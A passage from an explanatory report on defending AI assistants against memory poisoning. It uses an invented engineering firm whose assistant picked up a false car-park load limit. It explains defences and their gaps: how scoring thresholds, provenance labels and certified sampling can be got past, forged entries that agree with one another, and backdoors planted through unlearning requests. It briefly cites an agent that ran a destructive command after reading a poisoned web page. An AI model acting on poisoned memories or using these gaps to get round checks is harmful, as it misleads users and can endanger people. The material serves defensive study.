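| 3 | A seven-point checklist, which a second judge reviews | 15% on average with those three models, 77% with Llama |

The formulas for level 2 help explain why it let so much through. It calculates a vulnerability score

$$V = t \times (1 - o)$$

where t depends on the type of memory (1 for an instruction, 0 for a fact) and o on its origin (1 for the user, 0.2 for an untrusted email). It rejects anything that scores 0.6 or more. An instruction in an untrusted email scores 0.8 and fails. A fact scores 0 whoever sent it. If a stranger wrote that the car park's upper deck can carry 2.5 kilonewtons per square metre, only the separate usefulness score could keep the claim out, and an essential fact from a wholly unreliable source still scores 0.6 there, when 0.4 is enough.

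Level 3 first rejects any memory that the judge flags as possibly harmful or capable of changing the assistant's behaviour. It then combines scores for the source, sensitive content, contradictions, instructions, verifiability and likely future use. The second judge checks for signs that the message manipulated the first.

The check at retrieval drops memories that are irrelevant to the question, contradict trusted information or contain unverifiable claims from an untrusted source. It also drops memories that contain instructions, unless they come from a trusted source. With both this check and level 3 on, the whole attack succeeded less than 12 per cent of the time on average with GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini, and 20 per cent with Llama.

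Torres and colleagues measured how much screening lowered the quality of answers, but not how many useful memories it refused. With A-Mem, overlap with the correct answers (F1) fell by 0.01 to 0.04 under the stricter settings, and in most cases the assistant chose the right tool as often as before. Quality fell more with Llama because it blocked legitimate memories indiscriminately. A small average loss is reassuring for an office assistant, but less so for the engineer's model. Refusing one of her 3,000 entries would hardly change the average, even if that entry held the only note of the deck's true limit.

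The attackers in these tests didn't know about AM-Sentry, and the team acknowledges that an attacker who knew about its checks might get around them. The team chose the weights in AM-Sentry's formulas by intuition.

### Keeping a record with every entry

A screen will sometimes let a false entry through, and the firm then has to find out where the entry came from and what the assistant has based on it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, recommends storing each memory with its source, its author, the time, the supporting evidence and a history of changes. The system has to record these details when it writes the entry, because otherwise a later investigator can inspect only the wording.

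Suppose a colleague asks the engineer's assistant which car parks could take delivery vans, and the answer includes the upper deck. He vaguely remembers a problem there and looks up the records behind the answer:

| Entry | Content | Author | Date | Confirmed by | Derived from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 212 | Upper deck limited to 1.5 until repaired | Engineer | March 2019 | Engineer | Her report |
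| 2,871 | Upper deck repaired, limit back to 2.5 | Assistant | 4 May 2026 | Nobody | A property news page |
| 2,872 | Owner plans a weekend market on the upper deck | Assistant | 4 May 2026 | Nobody | The same page |
| 2,903 | Summary: all town-centre decks can carry 2.5 | Assistant | 2 June 2026 | Nobody | 2,871 and two other entries |
| 2,950 | Upper deck suitable for delivery vans | Assistant | 19 June 2026 | Nobody | 2,903 |

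The answer came from entry 2,950. He follows the last column back to entry 2,903, then to 2,871, and then to the web page. He then lists everything derived from that page, which adds the note about the market. That note may be true, but he now knows to check it. Searching the memory for "2.5" would have missed entry 2,950, the one that could lead to a van on the deck, because it contains no figure.

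*LMLineage* (2026) demonstrates a similar search that starts from the assistant's output. After an agent ran a destructive command, one click on the offending sentence led back to the poisoned piece of a web page. The demonstration was interactive and did not measure how often such a search finds the right source.

Several research systems use such records to withdraw whatever depends on a bad entry. *MemTX* (2026) revokes false beliefs and sets summaries aside until it can rebuild them from the remaining sources. It separately lists actions that can't be undone, which in the car park example might include an email telling a delivery firm to use the deck. The method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) first checks whether a trusted source independently supports an affected entry, which could save the correct parts of a summary like 2,903.

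*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems without this kind of repair left between 69.8 and 94.3 per cent of invalidated memories exposed. Its method reduced that to zero when it had a complete record of which entries had influenced which. Such a record is hard to keep, and *MemTX* points out that a system can't repair a derived entry if nobody recorded the derivation.

### MemLineage and inherited distrust

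A digital signature shows who wrote an entry and whether anyone has altered it since. It does little against entry 2,903, because the assistant did write that summary. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) therefore combines signatures with a label that passes from an entry to whatever the assistant derives from it.

Their system signs each entry and stores the identifiers of its parents, the entries in front of the model when it wrote the new one. It also keeps a log to which anyone with access can only add. Deleting an entry leaves a marker with the reason, so an administrator can't quietly remove one. The label runs from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and a new entry c inherits it from its parents p:

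$$\text{label}(c) = \max_{p}\ \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau] \times \text{label}(p)$$

The weight w estimates how strongly a parent influenced the new entry. The bracketed term is 1 if that weight exceeds a threshold τ and 0 otherwise, so the new entry takes the worst label among its influential parents. The web page has a label of 3. If every weight in the chain exceeds τ, entries 2,871, 2,903 and 2,950 also get a 3.

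Ouyang and Hou tested this over two sessions. In the first, an agent summarized an outside company's document and saved the summary. In the second, it retrieved only the summary and proposed to send an email. The email went out with no defence and with signatures alone, but MemLineage blocked it. These runs followed a fixed script, so they show that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often it would work in an office. In a small test with live models and no defence, GPT-5.3-codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 runs and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. Neither model took it in any run with the defence.

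MemLineage blocks sensitive actions, such as sending money or running code, but still lets the model use untrusted entries to answer ordinary questions. That is a sensible compromise for most assistants, but in the engineer's case the answer itself is the danger. By default, the model could still give a colleague 2.5 as the deck's load limit, so the firm would have to treat load limits as sensitive and require a trusted source before the model gives one.

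The labels also fail when links are missing or weak. An entry with no recorded parent counts as trusted by default. If a second model estimates the weights, its confidence may decline at each step. In one of Ouyang and Hou's schedules, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link has 70 per cent of the previous weight, so the fifth has 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth summary in a chain loses the warning. Counting every retrieved entry as a full parent avoids this, but it can spread distrust to summaries that used nothing from the web page.

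The default labels would also have missed the note about Halden's anchors, because it arrived as the engineer's own message and MemLineage treats user messages as trusted. To catch it, the record would need to show that the words came from a link.

### What a certified defence guarantees

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) offers a certified defence for shared memories. Such a defence puts a mathematical upper limit on how often attacks can succeed, provided its assumptions hold.

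The first part of SMSR blocks entries that an attacker writes directly to the database. A server uses a secret key to compute a code from each legitimate entry's text, session and time, then adds the code to the entry. The assistant ignores entries without a valid code. In Sharma's tests, this cut the success rate of such attacks from 93–100 per cent to zero. It made no real difference when a legitimate user planted the entry, because the server added a valid code to that entry too.

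The second part is for that case. The software retrieves 20 entries, draws five of them at random and has the model answer from those five. It does this five times. A judge labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the software returns an answer with the most common label. If one of the 20 entries is false, each draw has a 25 per cent chance of including it. The chance that at least three of the five draws include it is

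$$\sum_{i=3}^{5} \binom{5}{i}\, 0.25^{\,i}\, 0.75^{\,5-i} = 10.4\%$$

This certified limit assumes the worst case, in which the model gives the malicious answer whenever its input includes the false entry. In 450 trials on questions about an invented company's policies, the attack succeeded 8 per cent of the time.

The guarantee weakens quickly as false entries accumulate. With two among the 20, the limit is 40.2 per cent, and with three, 68.4 per cent. An owner therefore has to restrict how much one person can write, for example with quotas and a check for near-duplicates. The guarantee also requires that the key stay secret, that nobody can write to memory except through the signing server, and that the judge can recognize a malicious answer. The tests specified the correct and malicious answers for each scenario, but the engineer's firm has no such list of false load limits.

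Random draws could also leave out correct entries. If the engineer's true limit appears in only one of the 20 retrieved entries, that entry too would be in at least three of the five draws only 10.4 per cent of the time, and the assistant would usually reply that it has no record. Sharma found a much smaller loss, from 90 to 85 per cent of ordinary questions answered correctly, but his main test memory held only ten genuine entries, so each one appeared in the draws more often.

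A guarantee doesn't imply better results, either. In the same tests, a version of a rival method, A-MemGuard, held the attack to 3.8 per cent without a certificate. It compared the model's answers with and without memory, and used the answer without memory if they differed. This works badly for private facts because the base model has no information about the car park, so the comparison could reject the true limit as readily as the false one. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) adds that A-MemGuard fails when an attacker floods the memory with forged entries that agree with one another, because the forgeries become the consensus.

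### Risk scores and contradiction checks

Forcepoint's proposals are simpler and easier to explain to the people who would use them. Faizan suggests storing each memory with its source, the time and whether a user has confirmed it, then adding points for warning signs:

| Warning sign | Points |
|---|---|
| Contradicts an existing memory | 40 |
| Asks the assistant to remember something or always do it | 30 |
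| Introduces an unfamiliar company, contact or web domain | 30 |
| Concerns a sensitive subject, such as payments or security contacts | 20 |

Screening also considers the source's reputation, treating a company wiki as low risk and an unknown web page as high risk. If a new memory contradicts an existing one, the system holds the new one until a user confirms it.

Nobody has tested this scheme on a real assistant. Forcepoint's published demonstration program doesn't use these point values. It adds 25 points for each of several kinds of suspicious wording and another 25 if no user has confirmed the memory, and it doesn't check for contradictions. The checks in AM-Sentry resemble Faizan's proposals and are supported by much better evidence, though the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from checking for contradictions.

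A contradiction check could flag the car park entries, since entry 2,871 conflicts with entry 212, but it can show only that they disagree. When the engineer cut the limit from 2.5 to 1.5, her report contradicted the original drawings, and she was right. A system that always preferred the older entry would have kept the dangerous limit of 2.5. Facts in an office change constantly, which is why Torres and colleagues included moved meetings and extended deadlines in their simulated week.

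### A false fact from a trusted account

All these defences have trouble with a plausible claim from someone the firm trusts. Suppose a colleague tells the engineer's assistant, "The repairs to the upper deck finished last month, so the limit is back to 2.5." The message contains no web link, new supplier or odd instruction, but he may be lying, he may have confused two car parks, or somebody may have stolen his password.

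SMSR would sign the entry, and MemLineage would label it trusted. Under Faizan's scheme, it would get 40 points for the contradiction and probably no others, because his list of sensitive subjects doesn't include structural safety.

AM-Sentry's strictest level might not do better. Suppose the judge gives the claim full marks for its source, for containing no sensitive data, for giving no instructions and for likely future use, but zero for contradicting other memories and zero for verifiability. The final score is

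$$0.6 \times \frac{1 + 1}{2} + 0.4 \times \frac{0 + 0 + 1 + 1}{4} = 0.8$$

The entry clears the pass mark of 0.4, so only the separate test for potential harm could stop it. A judge without information about the corrosion has little basis for rating a load limit of 2.5 as more harmful than one of 1.5. Making the judge strict enough to reject every load limit would also keep out the correct one.

Provenance records still help after someone discovers the mistake. The records show the account and date, so an investigator can review everything else that came from that account. They may also expose a clumsy forgery, such as an entry in the engineer's name dated after she left. Gelfand and colleagues warn that when ownership is unclear, a departed worker's twin can keep the trust her coworkers placed in her long after the firm should have withdrawn the twin's access.

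To stop the false limit beforehand, somebody has to check the claim. Faizan's request for confirmation isn't enough if it goes to the colleague who made the claim. Gelfand and colleagues write that a convincing impersonation would be almost impossible to detect without "out-of-band confirmation", a check through a separate channel such as a phone call to a known number. This is their judgement about a future threat, and the defence is untested. A phone call also wouldn't expose a colleague who was lying or mistaken. For a load limit, the firm could also refuse any increase until a second engineer has seen the evidence. If contractors did repair the deck last month, there should be an invoice and an inspection report.

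## Testing and restoring one engineer's model: a worked example

Suppose the firm looks for the invoice and the inspection report and finds neither. Nobody has repaired the car park's upper deck, but the memory of the engineer's assistant contains a claim that somebody did, so the firm no longer knows what else in her model to trust. In the month she left, it saved a reference version containing her 40,000 documents, the adapter trained on them and a copy of the assistant's memory. In the two years since, it has added 1,200 documents about a hospital and two bridges and retrained the adapter once. The firm and its findings are invented, but a real firm could use these methods.

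### Have the files changed?

The quickest check uses cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing 1.5 to 2.5 in the car park report would give it a different hash. With a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to alter a file without changing its hash.

If the firm kept its list of hashes in an ordinary spreadsheet, someone who altered the report could alter the list too. If the list is digitally signed with a private key, anyone with the matching public key can check that it hasn't changed since. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a format for signing AI models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the format lists every file with its hash and uses one signature to cover the whole list. The signature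 goes in a separate file, so the originals stay as they are. The accompanying software, *model-signing 1.1.1*, checks the signature, then recalculates the hashes and compares them with the signed ones.

So far, the format is mainly used by publishers of finished models. NVIDIA, for example, signs the models in its public catalogue. But the software treats a model as a folder of files, and Mihai Maruseac, who leads the project, says in OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that it would need almost no changes to sign datasets or skill files. The firm could therefore put the archive, the adapter and the memory copy in one folder and sign them together.

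The commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require the user to name the expected signer when checking a signature. This matters because a tamperer can produce a valid signature by signing a forged folder with their own key. The administrator who runs the archive should not hold the firm's key. The software also works with keys stored on a USB device, so one of the partners could keep the firm's key locked in a drawer.

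*AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK, sets a higher standard. It recommends that whoever revises a document sign the revision, and that the database store it as a new entry beside the original. It also tells owners to check the database's certificate before each training run, and to abandon the run and audit the database if the check fails. Following this guidance would probably have stopped the firm from retraining on an altered archive.

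The assistant's memory changes every day, so a hash of the whole file would change every day too. The firm has to compare the memory with the saved copy entry by entry. For the original 40,000 documents, hashes work well:

| Result | Documents |
|---|---|
| Same hash as on the signed list | 39,630 |
| Different hash, same text, because IT staff converted the file to a newer format | 340 |
| Different text, with a correction signed by a named engineer | 18 |
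| Different text, with no explanation | 7 |
| Missing | 5 |

A hash can't distinguish a converted file from a forged one, so the firm used software to compare the text of all 365 changed files with the saved copies. Seven files have changes with no explanation, including the car park report, where the limit is 1.5 in the saved copy and 2.5 in the current one.

A valid signature shows that a file hasn't changed since someone signed it, not that its contents were true. If the tamperer had changed the report before the firm signed its list, every check would still have passed. NSA and its partners say that signed records of a file's origin do not by themselves show whether the content is "true". In a draft proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif says that signing a model's files doesn't cover where its training data came from or what the model later writes.

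### Writing questions with known answers

The firm therefore also has to test the model with questions. The engineer wrote some questions and answers before she left, and colleagues can write more from the signed copies of her documents. They shouldn't use the current archive, because someone may have altered the answers there too.

The model must also have no access to the answers. If someone saves them in a shared folder, automatic updating may add them to the archive, and the model could then pass the test by looking them up. For the same reason, the firm tests copies of the model that cannot save new memories.

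Different kinds of question detect different kinds of damage:

| Question | Damage it could reveal |
|---|---|
| What is the load limit for the upper deck? | A false fact |
| How much weight can 800 square metres of the deck carry in total? | A false fact that the model uses in calculations but doesn't state when asked |
| Why did she lower the limit, and what has to happen before anyone raises it? | Missing detail |
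| Which of these four anchors would she choose for a cracked slab? | A bias, if the firm asks several dozen questions like this |
| What limit did she set for a building she never assessed? | A tendency to invent answers |

Questions about detail need a marking scheme. A good answer to the question about the lowered limit mentions the corroded reinforcement and the repair, and earns a point for each. The answer "Load limits should reflect the structure's condition" is true but earns nothing because it mentions neither. Without a marking scheme, a lenient marker could pass a model whose source files someone had deliberately made vague. The firm should also count "I have no record of that" separately from wrong answers, since a sudden rise in these replies may mean that someone has deleted passages or planted denials.

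Before relying on the test, the firm needs to know what results it gives on an unaltered model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that compares two samples of answers from the same model, where any difference must be due to chance, and also tests the method on models with a known change. The firm can do the same by putting the questions to the reference version twice, then changing 20 facts in a spare copy and counting how many the test finds.

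### What 300 random questions can miss

Suppose colleagues might ask about 10,000 separate facts, and the firm tests 300 of them at random. If someone has altered 1 per cent of the model's answers, each question has a 99 per cent chance of missing the damage. The chance that all 300 miss it is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

So the test would find at least one altered answer about 95 per cent of the time. The chance falls quickly when the tampering is narrower:

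| Altered answers among 10,000 | Chance that 300 random questions include at least one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 1 | 3% |

The firm would have to ask 9,500 of the 10,000 questions to have a 95 per cent chance of including one particular fact. A random sample works well for finding broad damage, but it is very unlikely to catch an error in the car park's load limit. The firm therefore lists the 400 facts that could lead to injury if the model got them wrong, such as load limits and known defects, and tests each one.

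Even for a fact on the list, asking once may not be enough, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this variation from the variation due to the choice of questions. With a fixed list, only the variation between answers matters. If the model gives 2.5 in one answer out of five, asking once will miss the problem 80 per cent of the time, and asking ten times will miss it 11 per cent of the time.

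Lowering the model's temperature for the test, a setting that controls how much its answers vary, could make the result misleading. The model might give 1.5 every time in the test while colleagues, using the normal setting, still got 2.5 in one answer out of five. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against changing the temperature just to make results less noisy, partly because this changes the model's behaviour.

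### Telling damage from ordinary mistakes

The model also makes honest mistakes. Suppose the reference version's true error rate is 8 per cent and the current version's is 10. To detect that difference reliably by putting different random questions to each version, the firm would need this many questions per version:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.08 \times 0.92 + 0.10 \times 0.90)}{0.02^2} \approx 3{,}200$$

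The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many questions.

The firm needs far fewer if it puts the same questions to both versions. With different questions, one version may do worse simply because it got harder ones. With the same questions, any that both versions get right, or both get wrong, cancel out. Miller gives a general formula for such paired comparisons. If each version answers each question once, and every answer is either right or wrong, it becomes

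$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(d - 0.02^2)}{0.02^2}$$

where d is the share of questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the versions differ only because someone altered 2 per cent of the answers, the firm needs about 385 questions. If chance makes them differ on another 2 per cent, equally often in each direction, it needs about 780. If their mistakes were completely unrelated, d would be about 16 per cent and the firm would be back to 3,200.

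Averaging several answers to each question makes still smaller differences detectable. In Wang's example from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models have to differ by 11 percentage points for an unpaired test to give a significant result. Pairing and averaging together reduce this to 2 to 4 points for typical models.

But ten answers to one question don't count as ten questions, so *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, treats repeated answers as a group. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the true margin of error was three times what he got without grouping the questions by passage.

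### Separating updates from tampering

The firm puts its 300 random questions to both versions. Both are right on 270 questions and both are wrong on 20. Only the reference version is right on seven, and only the current version is right on three. The error rate is therefore 7.7 per cent for the reference version and 9 per cent for the current one. This difference could easily be chance, since ten coin tosses split at least as unevenly as seven to three about a third of the time. Somebody at the firm can also take a few minutes to read the ten pairs of answers where only one version was right.

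Of the seven answers that seem to have got worse, three are chance errors that mostly disappear when the firm repeats the question. The other four are correct updates that the answer sheet doesn't yet include. For example, a signed letter confirms that a client who used to want two quotes now wants three. None of the differences comes from the seven altered reports. If each report contained one false fact, 300 random questions had an 81 per cent chance of missing all seven.

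NSA and its partners suggest looking at the speed of a change. They consider a slow decline more likely to be data drift, meaning that the world has changed since the model was trained, and a sudden, dramatic change more likely to be an attack. This may help detect broad damage, but it could mislead the engineer's firm, because adding a whole hospital project changes many answers overnight and one false load limit barely changes the average.

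A better test is whether a dated document explains each new answer and someone other than the document's author can confirm it. Nine of the 400 critical facts have changed. Eight pass this test, but the one about the car park fails.

The firm then tests parts of the model separately to find where the false figure comes from. With search and memory switched off, both the current and the reference adapter give 2.5. The base model might well guess 2.5 without any tampering, so this result doesn't prove that the reference is corrupt too. The current version quotes the altered report when only search is switched on and the false repair when only memory is switched on, so the firm has to correct both.

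### Going back to the reference version

Switching to the reference version would restore the correct limit almost immediately. Before switching, the firm should run the 400 critical questions on the whole reference version, because saved copies can be tampered with too. Maruseac told OpenSSF about interns who had sabotaged other interns' training jobs by tampering with a saved copy of a half-trained model. When training restarted from that copy, the finished model was less accurate.

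The reference version contains nothing about the hospital or the two bridges, none of the 18 signed corrections, and no memories from the past two years. Restoring it may also bring back documents that someone had good reason to delete. If the five missing files are emails about the engineer's divorce, restoring them would override a legitimate request to delete them.

Saving a signed version every month would reduce the loss. If the seven reports matched the signed lists for 13 months and first differed in the 14th, the firm could go back to month 13. It would lose 11 months of updates, or about 550 of the 1,200 documents if they arrived evenly. Those documents would still be in the archive, so the firm could check them and return them to the retrieval store without waiting for the next training run.

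### Deleting a false memory and whatever came from it

A more selective repair keeps most of the newer memories. The firm deletes entry 2,871, the claim that somebody repaired the deck, and every entry the assistant derived from it. These include entry 2,950, a recommendation to use the deck for delivery vans. If the system kept provenance records, the firm can use them to find the derived entries.

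*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, lists logs, summaries, embeddings, stored prompts, shared memories and skill files as places where copies can survive. The provenance records may not lead to all of these copies, because a record of what a system read only approximates what a derived entry depends on (*MemShift*, 2026).

Zhao and colleagues' method withdraws every affected entry before rebuilding any of them, and puts a rebuilt entry back only once it and everything it depends on have passed a check. Until then, a colleague who asks about town-centre car parks might get no answer, which is better than a dangerous one.

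*memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, reports a test of seven clean-up procedures on a memory with 30 planted entries. It scores each procedure with the formula

$$RC = \frac{2 \times ER \times UR}{ER + UR} \times RR$$

ER measures how much of the false material the procedure removes, UR measures how much of the memory's usefulness it keeps, and RR measures how well it stops the false material from coming back. Doing nothing and wiping the whole memory both score zero. The best procedure deleted everything from untrusted sources and scored 0.64.

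Even that procedure can delete legitimate entries along with false ones. In the car park example, it would delete the note about the weekend market, which may be true but came from the same web page as the false repair. No automatic procedure could remove false instructions embedded in genuine entries from trusted sources without destroying useful memories. If one entry records both where the engineer found corrosion and an instruction to ignore it, deleting the entry also deletes the location. The memorywire tool sets such entries aside for a person to read.

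After the repair, the firm should compare the memory with a copy made beforehand. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, judges a repair by whether the false memory is gone and every honest memory that should survive is still there in some form. An assistant's statement that it has deleted something doesn't count as evidence.

The method in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* also reruns the affected steps to correct the final answer. But if the assistant has already emailed a delivery company to approve the deck for its vans, somebody needs to phone the company to withdraw the approval.

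### Retraining from a checked archive

Deleting memories has no effect on the adapter, which may have learned something from the seven altered reports. To remove anything it learned from them, the firm can train a new adapter from the original base model. It first restores the seven reports and keeps the 18 signed corrections. It also has someone read the 1,200 newer documents, which takes 40 hours at two minutes each.

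This keeps more of the honest work than the other options do. The new adapter can learn everything in the checked archive, including the hospital and the bridges, but it will lack any later adjustments, such as training on colleagues' corrections, unless the firm saved the data behind them. Chance differences between training runs may also make some answers worse, so the firm has to repeat the known-answer test.

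Retraining can fail if the firm hasn't found all the altered documents. If someone had poisoned 250 and the firm found 200, the new adapter would be trained on the other 50, which might be enough to plant a backdoor. The NSA and its partners suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber the poison. Given the results of Souly and colleagues, this would probably do little against a backdoor, though it might help against the false load limit.

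Other models may need retraining too. If the altered report was in a shared folder, the firm's models of other engineers could have been trained on it. Maruseac hopes that signed records will eventually let an owner mark a dataset as bad and get a list of every model trained on it.

### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training examples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In principle, the firm could use it to remove the influence of the seven altered reports from the adapter and keep everything else.

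In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters that they had fine-tuned on film reviews. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10 per cent of the computing power used in the original training. No method completely removed the poison, and none did as well as retraining without the poisoned examples.

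The methods repaired general damage better than targeted changes. In one test, 1,250 poisoned images reduced the classifier's accuracy to 70 per cent. Further training on the clean images raised it to 87 per cent, close to the 89 per cent from full retraining. But the same approach usually failed against attacks on particular answers, which a false load limit more closely resembles. Unlearning can also erase what a model learned from genuine work. In the same test, gradient ascent, which reverses the training on the poisoned examples, reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance.

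Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for these failures. Poisoned examples seem to move a model's weights further than ordinary ones do, and in directions that training on clean data doesn't reverse. They checked this only on simple models, and even their language model was tiny by current standards. *MUBox* (2025) also found that success at removing poison varied greatly with the type of attack, again on an image classifier. *RapidUn* (2025) comes closer to the engineer's case, testing a newer method mainly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA adapters and about 10 per cent poisoned data. It still uses retraining on cleaned data as the strong but computationally demanding standard for comparison.

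The main reason to prefer unlearning is that retraining a leading commercial model from scratch is very expensive. That reason is weak for the engineer's model, because retraining one person's adapter takes hours, or perhaps days, on a single graphics card.

Unlearning gives a tamperer another opportunity. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes how an attacker can plant a backdoor during unlearning. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes an attack in which someone adds poisoned examples along with others that mask their effect, then asks the owner to delete the masking examples. This attack also works with ordinary retraining. If a former colleague asks the firm to remove 30 old emails from the engineer's archive, the firm should run the known-answer test again after it retrains without them.
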